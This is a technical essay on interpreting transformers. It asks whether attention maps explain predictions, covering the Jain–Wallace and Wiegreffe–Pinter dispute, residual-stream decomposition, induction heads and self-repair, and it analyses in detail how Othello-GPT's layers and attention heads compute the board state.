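Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens in real heads when the input is long enough. Let the input have $n$ positions and let the head's value vectors have $d_v$ numbers each. A change $\delta$ in the weights at one position leaves the output alone if

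$$\sum_{j} \delta_j v_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j} \delta_j = 0$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$. The first condition amounts to $d_v$ equations, and the second, which keeps the total at 1, adds one more. With $n$ unknowns, at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent changes remain whenever that number is positive. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive.

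BERT's heads have size 64, so for passages of more than 65 tokens, different attention weights can give the same prediction. A vision transformer with 197 positions and heads of the same size has at least 132 independent ways to change a row of weights without affecting the prediction. Othello-GPT's heads also have size 64, but its weights don't have this ambiguity because a game has at most 60 moves.

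To deal with the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's last three layers, raw attention peaks sharply on punctuation. Effective attention doesn't, so the most prominent feature of those layers' attention maps had no effect on the heads' output. But effective attention weights can be negative and are no longer shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights are unique and still form a proper set of shares.

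The proof probably undermines attention maps less than it seems to. A network computes one particular set of weights, and they correctly describe which positions the head attended to. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the proof covers only the step from weights to output. The weights come from queries and keys, whose size also limits which weights a head can produce, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternatives. Treating the weights as the reason for the prediction is still a problem, because the same prediction might have come with a quite different map.

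### The 2019 dispute

That possibility was central to a debate between two papers, neither of which tested a transformer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studied BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then averaged the word vectors, and the output layer received only that average. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and finding diagnoses in hospital notes.

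Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how much the output responds to a small change in the word, and the effect of deleting the word. The agreement was weak. The rank correlation with gradients, where 1 would mean the same order, was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. They then replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, and the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the weak agreement because each of its vectors can contain information from every other word. Their comparison is a fairly direct test of this mixing problem.

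Next, the researchers kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01. For a scathing film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network gave the same probability that the review was negative. An exception was diabetes, where a few words in the patient notes practically settle the diagnosis. When the network had predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change its output.

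Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and deletion convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked these weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not prove the first wrong.

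Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the same kind of network. They first trained networks with equal weights on every word. On the two news tasks, these did almost as well as the originals (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so attention could explain little on those tasks. They also retrained the original network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights varied a great deal on the diabetes task for patients without the disease.

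For their third test, they trained one network per task to match the original network's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This was harder than finding different weights for one text at a time, but it worked. On film reviews, the new network was as accurate as the original, and its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69.

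In the final test, they gave fixed weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word without its context. If the weights say something real about which words matter, they should help. The scores are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
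| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights were more useful than the ones the classifier learned for itself, and the imitator's were much worse except on anaemia. Trained attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show why the network made a particular prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't claim it does. They distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what the network did. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that anyone who wants the one true faithful explanation should be cautious about using it.

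### What survives for deep transformers

Of Jain and Wallace's results, the one about mixing applies best to transformers, because the vectors in the last layer of a deep transformer have already been mixed many times. In one respect, a transformer's output is harder to explain from attention weights than the output of the BiLSTMs, because the residual stream carries earlier results past the last layer's attention, whereas everything the BiLSTMs' output layer received had passed through the attention weights.

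Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test remains a sensible first step. The table classifier TabPFNv2 passes it easily, because its accuracy collapsed with equal weights in one layer. It is less clear what an attention map could explain about a single prediction if the weights hardly change between inputs, as with some heads in Othello-GPT.

Newer intervention tests give mixed results. *CVTA* (2026) studies a model that predicts time series from several variables. Removing the three variables with the least attention had almost no effect on the model's errors, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compares attention with the effect of removing inputs in a fake-speech detector. The correlation was 0.62 in one test setting and −0.28 in another, where it was not statistically significant. The attention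 maps were equally stable in both settings, so a map that is consistent from run to run may still be misleading.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer of small language models, which increased the attention these tokens received by 16–24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B predicted no better, OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at long ones, and LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, though only two runs support that. Inserting a new comma between clauses did help GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B. They conclude that such tokens matter for what the network computes at their positions, not for how much attention they receive. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five places back, and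 a model might use its attention weights faithfully without benefiting from more attention to prepositions.

Correlations with gradients need similar caution, because there is no agreed standard to compare with, and Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods for scoring inputs in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

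Mondal and Jagtap (2026) report in *In Transformer We Trust?* that attention maps are still widely used for debugging. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants to rank inputs by importance would choose attention over methods designed for that purpose. One answer is to use the weights as one part of an importance score. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply each weight by the gradient of the predicted category's logit with respect to that weight, with negative gradients set to zero, and average the results over every head in every layer.

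## How the residual stream spreads a computation over layers

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the final vector at one position in Othello-GPT is a sum. With $a^l$ for the attention output of layer $l$ and $m^l$ for its MLP output, it is

$$x^8 = x^0 + \sum_{l=0}^{7} a^l + \sum_{l=0}^{7} m^l$$

and the logit for move $k$ measures how well that vector matches the move's own vector $w_k$ in the unembedding matrix:

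$$\mathrm{logit}_k = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(x^0\cdot w_k + \sum_{l=0}^{7} a^l\cdot w_k + \sum_{l=0}^{7} m^l\cdot w_k\right)$$

Of these seventeen direct effects, the attention in the last layer supplies one.

The divisor $\sigma$ comes from layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the 512 numbers, divides by their spread $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues merge everything except the division into the neighbouring weights, here $w_k$ (plus a constant). The division is harder to handle because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds $\sigma$ at the value it had when the network made its prediction, so the terms add up exactly.

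These contributions add up only for that one run. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 2 before scaling and $\sigma$ is 2, so the logit is 2.5. Removing the second component would leave 1.5 if $\sigma$ stayed at 2. But if the stream becomes smaller and $\sigma$ falls to 1.6, the logit is about 1.9, even though the first component's output has not changed.

A later component can also cancel what an earlier one added. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this by responding to a pattern in the stream and writing its negative back. They suggest this frees scarce space in the stream. In Othello-GPT, for example, 16,384 neurons share a stream of 512 numbers.

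### Counting routes

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes image networks with a residual stream as a collection of routes from input to output. Each route passes through some blocks and skips the others, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ routes. Othello-GPT has eight layers with two blocks each, an attention layer and an MLP, which makes $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ routes. Half of them, 32,768, bypass the last attention layer. The 256 routes that bypass every attention layer can carry only the newest move.

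Veit and colleagues tested the idea by deleting blocks from a trained 54-block residual network. Deleting any single block removes half the routes, but for most blocks this did not noticeably change accuracy. In an older network without connections that bypass layers, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten blocks from the residual network leaves about one route in a thousand, but it still classified roughly 80% of the images correctly.

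Half of Othello-GPT's routes bypass the last attention layer, but this doesn't mean that half of its computation does, because the count doesn't measure how much each route contributes. In the 54-block network, more than 95% of the routes pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but routes longer than about 20 blocks supplied hardly any of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training. The fraction also depends on what counts as a block. If each of Othello-GPT's eight heads is a separate option, every attention layer offers nine choices (one of the heads, or none), the total number of routes rises to about 11 billion, and only one in nine bypasses the last attention layer.

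The contributions of different routes through the network can't simply be added up, because an MLP responds to its whole input at once, and its output doesn't divide into a part due to layer 2 and a part due to layer 5. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes later theoretical attempts to write a residual network's computation as a sum over paths, including a framework called Jet Expansions. The sum is simple only if the network has no MLPs and its attention weights are held fixed.

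Elhage and colleagues studied such a network, with two layers of attention and no MLPs. With 12 heads per layer, its logits split into 169 terms: one directly from the input, 24 that pass through a single head, and 144 that pass through a head in each layer. Removing the two-head terms, 85% of the total, made the network only slightly worse at predicting text, though the researchers thought these terms might matter more in larger models. The test kept the attention weights fixed, so it didn't measure how much the first layer affects where the second layer attends.

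### Direct and total effect in numbers

An invented two-layer network shows what a direct effect leaves out. Its starting vector contributes nothing to the logit of interest, and $\sigma$ is constant throughout.

| Component | Normal run | First MLP removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MLP, layer 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
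| Logit | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The first MLP has a direct effect of 0.4 on the logit. The attention in layer 1 also relies on what this MLP wrote, and contributes only 0.2 instead of 1.5 when the MLP is removed. Removing the MLP therefore lowers the logit by 1.7 in total, and the 1.3 lost through the attention is the MLP's indirect effect.

*Successor Heads* (2023) gives a procedure for measuring each of the three effects. For the direct effect, the network runs normally and the component's output is replaced only in the final sum. For the total effect, the output is replaced as soon as the component produces it, so every later component can react. The indirect effect is measured the same way as the total effect, except that the original output is restored in the final sum. In the example, restoring it adds 0.4 back to the logit, bringing it to 1.2, which is 1.3 below normal.

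The last attention layer directly contributes 1.5 to this logit, or 60% of it, but 1.3 of that would be missing if the first MLP had not run. Direct effects alone therefore make a map of the layer's attention weights look like a better explanation than it is. Total effects include such dependencies, but they can't be read as shares of the logit. If removing the last attention layer leaves the last MLP unchanged, the attention layer's total effect is 1.5. Adding the first MLP's total effect of 1.7 gives 3.2, which is more than the whole logit because the 1.3 is counted twice.

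An earlier component can influence a later attention head in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. It can change the query at the position that gathers information, the keys at the positions the head can attend to, or the values the head collects from them. Changing the queries or keys alters the attention weights, while changing the values alters only the content collected. If the first MLP in the example affected the head only through the values, removing it would leave layer 1's attention map unchanged but lower the logit from 2.5 to 0.8.

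### Induction heads

The best-known example of two attention layers working together is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in their two-layer networks and tested them on the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*.

Suppose the network splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", has read the name once, and has just reached another "D". It should predict "urs". To do this, the head in layer 1 has to find a piece that came after a "D", but the starting vector for "urs" contains no information about its neighbours. A head in layer 0 adds this information at every position by attending to the previous position and copying the piece there.

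| Position | Word piece | Added by the layer 0 head | Match with the query "came after D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | urs | came after "D" | yes |
| 3 | ley | came after "urs" | no |
| 4 | was | came after "ley" | no |
| 5 | D | came after "was" | no |

At position 5, the layer 1 head's query matches the key at position 2. The head puts most of its attention weight there, reads "urs", and raises the logit for "urs". This is K-composition because the layer 0 head changed the keys.

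The layer 1 attention map shows a strong link from the second "D" to the first "urs". This link is useful, and for quite a few word pieces such links nearly explain which piece the network predicts. But the map doesn't show why layer 1 attends to position 2. It does so because of the first "D", which has almost no weight on the map. The layer 0 map does show a link from "urs" back to "D", but it shows the same link between every other pair of neighbours, and nothing in it suggests that this one matters for a prediction three positions later. Elhage and colleagues use induction heads as an example of how an attention map can be both very informative and misleading.

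They also warn that gradients may not help. If the head already puts almost all its attention on one position, a small change in the key hardly alters the attention weights, so a gradient-based method assigns little importance to the first "D".

To check that the heads match repeated pieces rather than rely on which words tend to go together, the researchers fed the network random word pieces, repeated three times. The heads still found the earlier occurrence and attended to the piece after it. This mechanism needs at least two layers of attention, and induction heads appeared only in networks that had them. The team later published a correction showing that the circuit is somewhat more complicated than the table suggests, because two of the induction heads also use a layer 0 head that attends to the last several pieces.

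### The board becomes clearer layer by layer

Nanda and colleagues tracked the board state through Othello-GPT by training a separate linear probe for each layer. They trained the probes on 3.5 million games, with squares labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", and tested them on 1,000 other games. They also applied the logit lens at each layer and recorded how often the top predicted move was illegal.

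| After layer | Squares read correctly | Wrong squares per board | Top move illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 5.8 | 21.5% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 3.3 | 15.2% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 1.8 | 11.2% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.1 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 0.6 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 0.3 | 0.1% |

(The paper labels its first probe reading $x^0$, which elsewhere in the paper means the stream before any layer has run. But at that point a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time, so the 90.9% almost certainly comes from after layer 0.)

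Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, so the first layer contributes a lot, partly because its attention already finds most of the empty squares. Each of the next few layers reduces the number of wrong squares by roughly a third to a half, as attention brings in more information about past moves and MLPs work out which discs have flipped. The residual stream already encodes the board with 99.6% accuracy when the attention in layer 7 reads it, so layer 7's attention weights cannot show how earlier layers computed the board.

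The figures depend on which labels the probes use for the squares. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached at most about 75% accuracy. Li and colleagues, who first tried those labels, concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Neel Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* explains the failure. A probe trained only on Black's turns is nearly the negative of one trained only on White's turns, so a single black-or-white probe trained on all turns has to average two nearly opposite directions.

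The post also reports that a probe trained on the stream after layer 6 worked well when applied after layer 4, but less well after layers 3 and 7. Neighbouring layers seem to represent the board in a similar format, which lets a later layer add to an unfinished result instead of starting again. Because a probe's score is a linear function of the stream, it splits into contributions from each component, just as a logit does. A researcher can calculate how much the MLP in layer 2 contributed to reading D4 as "yours", and later work on Othello-GPT relies heavily on this method.

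The network sometimes computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. From about the thirtieth move on, Nanda and colleagues found increasingly often that the logit lens gave all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe got all 64 squares right. This still happened when they required the probe to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make a move legal. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough to find them. The team suspects that the network runs several methods in parallel.

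### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses the board state that the probes read, Nanda and colleagues edited that state in the residual stream and checked whether the predicted moves changed too. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the stream at every layer. They then took the network's top $N$ moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out.

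With the edit, the network averaged 0.10 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.72 without it when its moves were scored against the altered board. Erasing a disc worked even better, with 0.02 errors compared with 2.73. The edit also worked in the second half of the game (0.11 compared with 1.99), so the network still uses the board there, even if it also has a quicker method.

Li and colleagues had earlier used a more complicated edit, based on nonlinear probes, and got 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the errors were lower still, at 0.06 against 2.59. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so the network must be applying something like the rules to whatever board its residual stream encodes. This is stronger evidence than any probe accuracy, although editing the stream at every layer changes it more than the network itself ever does.

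The edits have to be repeated because the computation is spread over layers. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they flipped the disc on C4 in one layer, and the next layer restored the original colour. The colour stayed flipped only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Later attention layers still collect information from earlier positions, where the board is unedited, and earlier layers have already written other information based on the old board to the stream. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that the edit fails unless it covers enough layers.

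In the case studies in Nanda's blog post, a single edit reversing one square's direction after layer 4 often made the newly legal move likely, though less likely than ordinary legal moves. One case worked only when he made the edit after layer 3. He took this as a sign that the network finishes computing different parts of the board at different depths.

### Squares and colours as separate parts

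Linear probes describe the board as 192 unrelated directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions share parts. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state, and it converts the residual stream into a matrix $B$ that records which state goes with which square. The score for square $s$ having state $c$ is

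$$\mathrm{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

A board with only two squares shows how this works. Let D4 be (1, 0) and D5 be (0, 1), and let "empty" be (1, 0), "mine" (0, 1) and "yours" (0, −1). If D4 is "yours" and D5 is "mine", the matrix is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by D4's vector selects the first row, (0, −1), which gives a score of 1 for "yours", −1 for "mine" and 0 for "empty". Flipping D4 means replacing that row with (0, 1).

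In the real probe, 52 numbers per square and 2 per state were enough for 99% accuracy. The 64 square vectors can't all be perpendicular in 52 dimensions, so they overlap slightly. The probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Ordinary compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85% accuracy, so the reduction comes from representing squares and states separately.

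The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, although the network was never given that layout. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. Some of this could come from the probe's design or from the kinds of boards that occur in games, so Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on artificial vectors that encode the same boards at random. Distance in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors for Othello-GPT, compared with 24% for the artificial vectors.

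Swapping a square's state in $B$ and converting the change back to the residual stream edits the network's moves with almost no errors, even for several squares at once. The researchers tried many edit strengths for each position, which makes the test a little generous. More importantly, they don't claim that Othello-GPT itself multiplies squares by states. With 64 numbers per square instead of 52, their probe is just the linear probes written differently. They found a more compact description of the board in the stream, but didn't determine which components write it there.

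### What the logit lens misses

In the last column of the Othello table, the share of illegal moves falls from 21.5% to 0.1%, which seems to show the network gradually settling on legal moves. But the logit lens can't show the board state behind those moves. For example, D4 is a centre square that nobody plays on, so it has no logit. The logit lens therefore can't display its state at any layer, even though the probes recover it from the stream with high accuracy and the legality of nearby moves depends on it. In the induction example, too, the layer 0 head writes "came after D" at the position of "urs", which is essential later but doesn't predict the next word piece.

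The logit lens can also make a prediction look more advanced than it is. Nanda notes in the post that the probe direction for an empty square overlaps strongly with the unembedding vector for a move to that square, which makes sense because only empty squares can be legal moves. If an early layer has only computed that C2 is empty, the lens may already show C2 as a promising move. Some of the legal moves that the lens shows after layer 0 may appear more because of this overlap than because of any check for enclosed discs.

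Elhage and colleagues prefer to decompose the residual stream and measure how much each head and neuron contributes to a logit. Unlike the logit lens, this identifies the source of each contribution. But it measures only direct effects, so it would attribute almost none of the logit to the layer 0 head in the induction example.

### Compensation after ablation

Ablation measures total effects, and in the worked example this was the better measure. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, and the two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers. This is surprising, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later ones.

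To see why, they measured every layer's direct effect before and after removing one layer. When they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed substantially more than usual. They call this compensation the Hydra effect, although it is only partial. The other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less.

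The behaviour of the MLPs can be explained without a backup system. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to a logit and a later MLP always cancels 40% of that. Ablating the attention layer removes both the 2 and the MLP's −0.8, so the logit falls by only 1.2. The extra contribution from layer 20 is harder to explain this way, because it was absent before the ablation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines the amount of compensation, or self-repair, as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For the first MLP in the worked example, the formula gives −1.7 − (−0.4) = −1.3. The paper calls a negative result downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the missing output. Ablating a component can cause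 both self-repair and breakage, and the formula then gives only their net effect.

Dropout may encourage compensation. It switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, and Nanda noticed that its last MLP sometimes lowered a move's logit, and lowered it less when he had patched something earlier in the network. But dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a language model trained without it.

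If we ablate the attention in layer 7 of Othello-GPT, only the MLP in the same layer and a change in $\sigma$ could compensate. The effect of ablating layer 2's attention is harder to interpret, because five more attention layers and six MLPs can still react to it.

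## What earlier attention layers contribute in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT's attention layers have to combine information from many moves at once, because a game can last 60 moves and the network's eight layers are too few to update the board after each move, as a short program could. Much of what the attention layers carry between sequence positions is a partly computed board.

### Sixty moves in eight layers

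The limit arises because each layer's attention can read only what earlier layers have computed. In the design that Li and colleagues used, attention in layer 3 reads the streams of the current and earlier positions as they stood after layer 2. Suppose a single layer could work out the board after a move from the board before it. Position 1 would have its board after layer 0, position 2 could read and update that board in layer 1, and position 8 would finish in layer 7, the last layer, leaving none for position 9. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take 60 layers.

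Each position therefore finishes its board too late for the next position to use it in building its own. If position 19 completes its board in layer 5, position 20 can't read it until layer 6, by which time position 20 should already have its own board. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the transformer design, since shallow layers can't access what deeper layers compute.

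If every step of a task just swaps two objects, a network can take a shortcut by merging neighbouring swaps into pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on. The same paper cites a proof that one task of tracking $n$ changes takes $\log n + 1$ layers, about seven for 60 changes if the logarithm is base 2. Othello moves are harder to merge because the discs that a move flips depend on the board at the time.

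The order of moves is also a problem. If one move turns a disc black and another turns it white, the later move decides its colour, but a head only adds up what it collects. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that attention can't combine a series of updates in a way that fully accounts for their order. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed-depth transformer can solve such problems in general for sequences of arbitrary length. This makes an approximate method seem more likely, although a perfect Othello-GPT is still possible because no game exceeds 60 moves.

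The limit also matters in practice. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to output the exact board after a series of moves from real chess games. Recurrent networks, which pass a state from each step to the next, did much better than a transformer at both sizes tested, about 3 and 8 million parameters.

Othello-GPT can copy unfinished boards between positions and improve them layer by layer. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers some evidence that earlier positions prepare information for later ones. It compares a normal six-layer Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training gives earlier positions no credit for helping later predictions. Probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic network. That network also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so part of the difference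 may come from its being a worse network.

### Finding the empty squares

Which squares are empty is the easiest part of the board state to compute. A square stays occupied once a player has used it, so the order of the moves doesn't matter, and one attention layer can do nearly all of the computation.

Before the attention in layer 0, the residual stream at each position holds only the newest move and its place in the move list. A probe at that point can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy. After layer 0's attention but before its MLP, Nanda and colleagues measured 98.9% accuracy, or less than one wrong square per board on average.

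They describe the heads as broadcasting each move to all later positions. To check what the heads write, they took the starting vector $e_m$ of a move $m$ and multiplied it by the value and output matrices of a layer 0 head $h$:

$$\mathrm{PLAYED}_h(m) = e_m W_V^h W_O^h$$

They compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average over the 60 playable squares was −0.862. Two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so these directions are very strongly opposed. This shows, from the weights alone and without running any games, that the heads write something close to "not empty".

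For a second test, which did use games, the team built 4,569 pairs of move lists, one containing A4 and the other with a different move in its place. They then measured how each layer 0 head changed the probe's reading of A4. Which heads mattered depended on which player had taken A4.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces the process head by head. L0H2 attends mostly to the move one step back, and L0H3 to the move two steps back. In the main example, a player takes B3 on move 30, and L0H2 copies that information to the next position, where it lowers the score for "B3 is empty". L0H0 and L0H7 spread their attention over all moves an odd number of steps back, and L0H6 does the same for even numbers. The note confirms the copying in detail only for L0H2 and L0H3. Attention doesn't have to copy the newest move, because its vector is already at the right position.

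Broadcasting gives the network a record of who took each square and how long ago. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses this record as a baseline for judging board probes, and describes it as the board if no disc ever flipped. In the sample game that opens with C4, Black's first move turns D4 black, but such a board would still show it as white.

### Heads that follow one player

Colours are harder, partly because the labels "mine" and "yours" swap with every turn. A disc that is "mine" at position 18 is always "yours" at position 19, and a "yours" disc becomes "mine" unless the new move flips it. But a head applies the same matrices to every position it attends to, so it can't swap the labels from some positions and keep those from others. If it attended equally to all positions, the labels would largely cancel.

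Heads that attend to only one player's moves avoid this problem. Such a head can always swap the labels if it attends to positions an odd number of steps back, and always keep them if the number is even. In layer 0, L0H0, L0H2 and L0H7 attend to the moves of the player about to move, while L0H3 and L0H6 attend to those of the player who has just moved. Nanda and colleagues group these five heads the same way but give the two groups opposite names, apparently because their names take the viewpoint of the player who has just moved.

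Hazineh and colleagues sorted all 64 heads of an eight-layer Othello network by what they attend to. Converted from percentages to heads out of eight, their results are:

| Layer | Player about to move | Player who just moved | Last move or two | First move | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
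| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The head counts are presumably fractional because a head can fall into different groups in different games. About 41 of the 48 heads in layers 0 to 5 attend to one player's moves, compared with about 4 of the 16 in the last two layers. The early ones attend to moves throughout the game, while later ones attend mostly to the nearest moves, perhaps because nearby positions by then contain a fairly complete representation of the board.

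*Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, an earlier write-up of the same project by Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, suggests that the heads attending to the first move may just be inactive, much like attention sinks in language models. They also traced each move in a one-layer Othello network from its starting vector through a head to the logits, and the resulting matrix looked random. Nanda and colleagues found clear structure in their eight-layer network because they compared the heads' output with the probe's "empty" direction rather than the logits.

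The alternating pattern depends mainly on the order of the moves. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied a smaller Othello network, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, in which head L1H0 attends to the other player's moves. They split the head's attention score between positions 14 and 13 into parts, and the largest came from the position numbers and from layer 0 information about which player had made each move, not from where the discs were.

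As a result, attention maps in Othello-GPT look much the same from game to game. Across 200 games, the attention weights had an average variance of 0.0007 within a head, so a typical weight varied by about 0.03.

Unmarked forfeited turns should disrupt attention heads that rely on counting, because they break the alternation between players. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that Othello-GPT predicts a legal move 99.94% of the time overall but 98.67% of the time after a forfeited turn, which makes errors about twenty times as common. This is consistent with heads relying on counting, but nobody has shown that these heads cause the errors.

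Some heads do respond to particular moves. In a network trained on a 6-by-6 version of Othello, L2H5 attends to the move D5 if a player has made it, and otherwise mostly to the first move. It then writes whether D5 is empty. A person can read this attention map easily, but layer 0 has already computed which squares are empty, so it isn't clear what the head adds.

*Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) found that a chess language model also has heads that follow one player, mostly in the first seven of its twelve layers.

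### Copying colours from earlier positions

The residual stream also records which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues tested probes for this, which reached an F1 score of 0.75 after layer 0 and 0.95 after layer 3. When they removed the "flipped" direction for one disc, the network's moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped, and errors measured against that altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

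It is surprising that the network stores a record of flips, since it can't update the board one flip at a time. The previous colour circuit, a mechanism one researcher proposed in 2025, would give this record a use. On this account, the heads that follow one player copy the colour of every disc from earlier positions, giving more weight to positions where the disc flipped and less to older moves. This lets the attention layer estimate the board just before the newest move. The MLP then only has to place the new disc and flip the ones it encloses.

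This happens on D3 in one game. At position 16, Black's move turns the disc on D3 black, and the stream at that position records the flip after layer 0. But at position 18, the stream still represents D3 as white. White moves at position 19, so Black is next and a black disc counts as "mine".

When the stream at position 19 enters layer 1, a probe reads D3 as "yours", meaning white. The attention in layer 1 changes this to "mine", D3's colour before White's newest move, with the largest contribution coming from position 16. The MLP in the same layer then changes it back to "yours", because the move flips D3. The first reading had the right colour, but apparently by luck.

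Invented numbers show how position 16 can outweigh position 18. Suppose a head at position 19 collects from three earlier positions, where a positive number means black and a recent flip makes the signal three times as strong:

| Position | Attention weight | Signal for D3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.5 | −1 (white, wrongly) | −0.5 |
| 16 | 0.3 | +3 (just flipped to black) | +0.9 |
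| 14 | 0.2 | −1 (white) | −0.2 |

The total is +0.2, so the head correctly writes that D3 was black. But its attention map would highlight position 18, which contributed toward the wrong answer.

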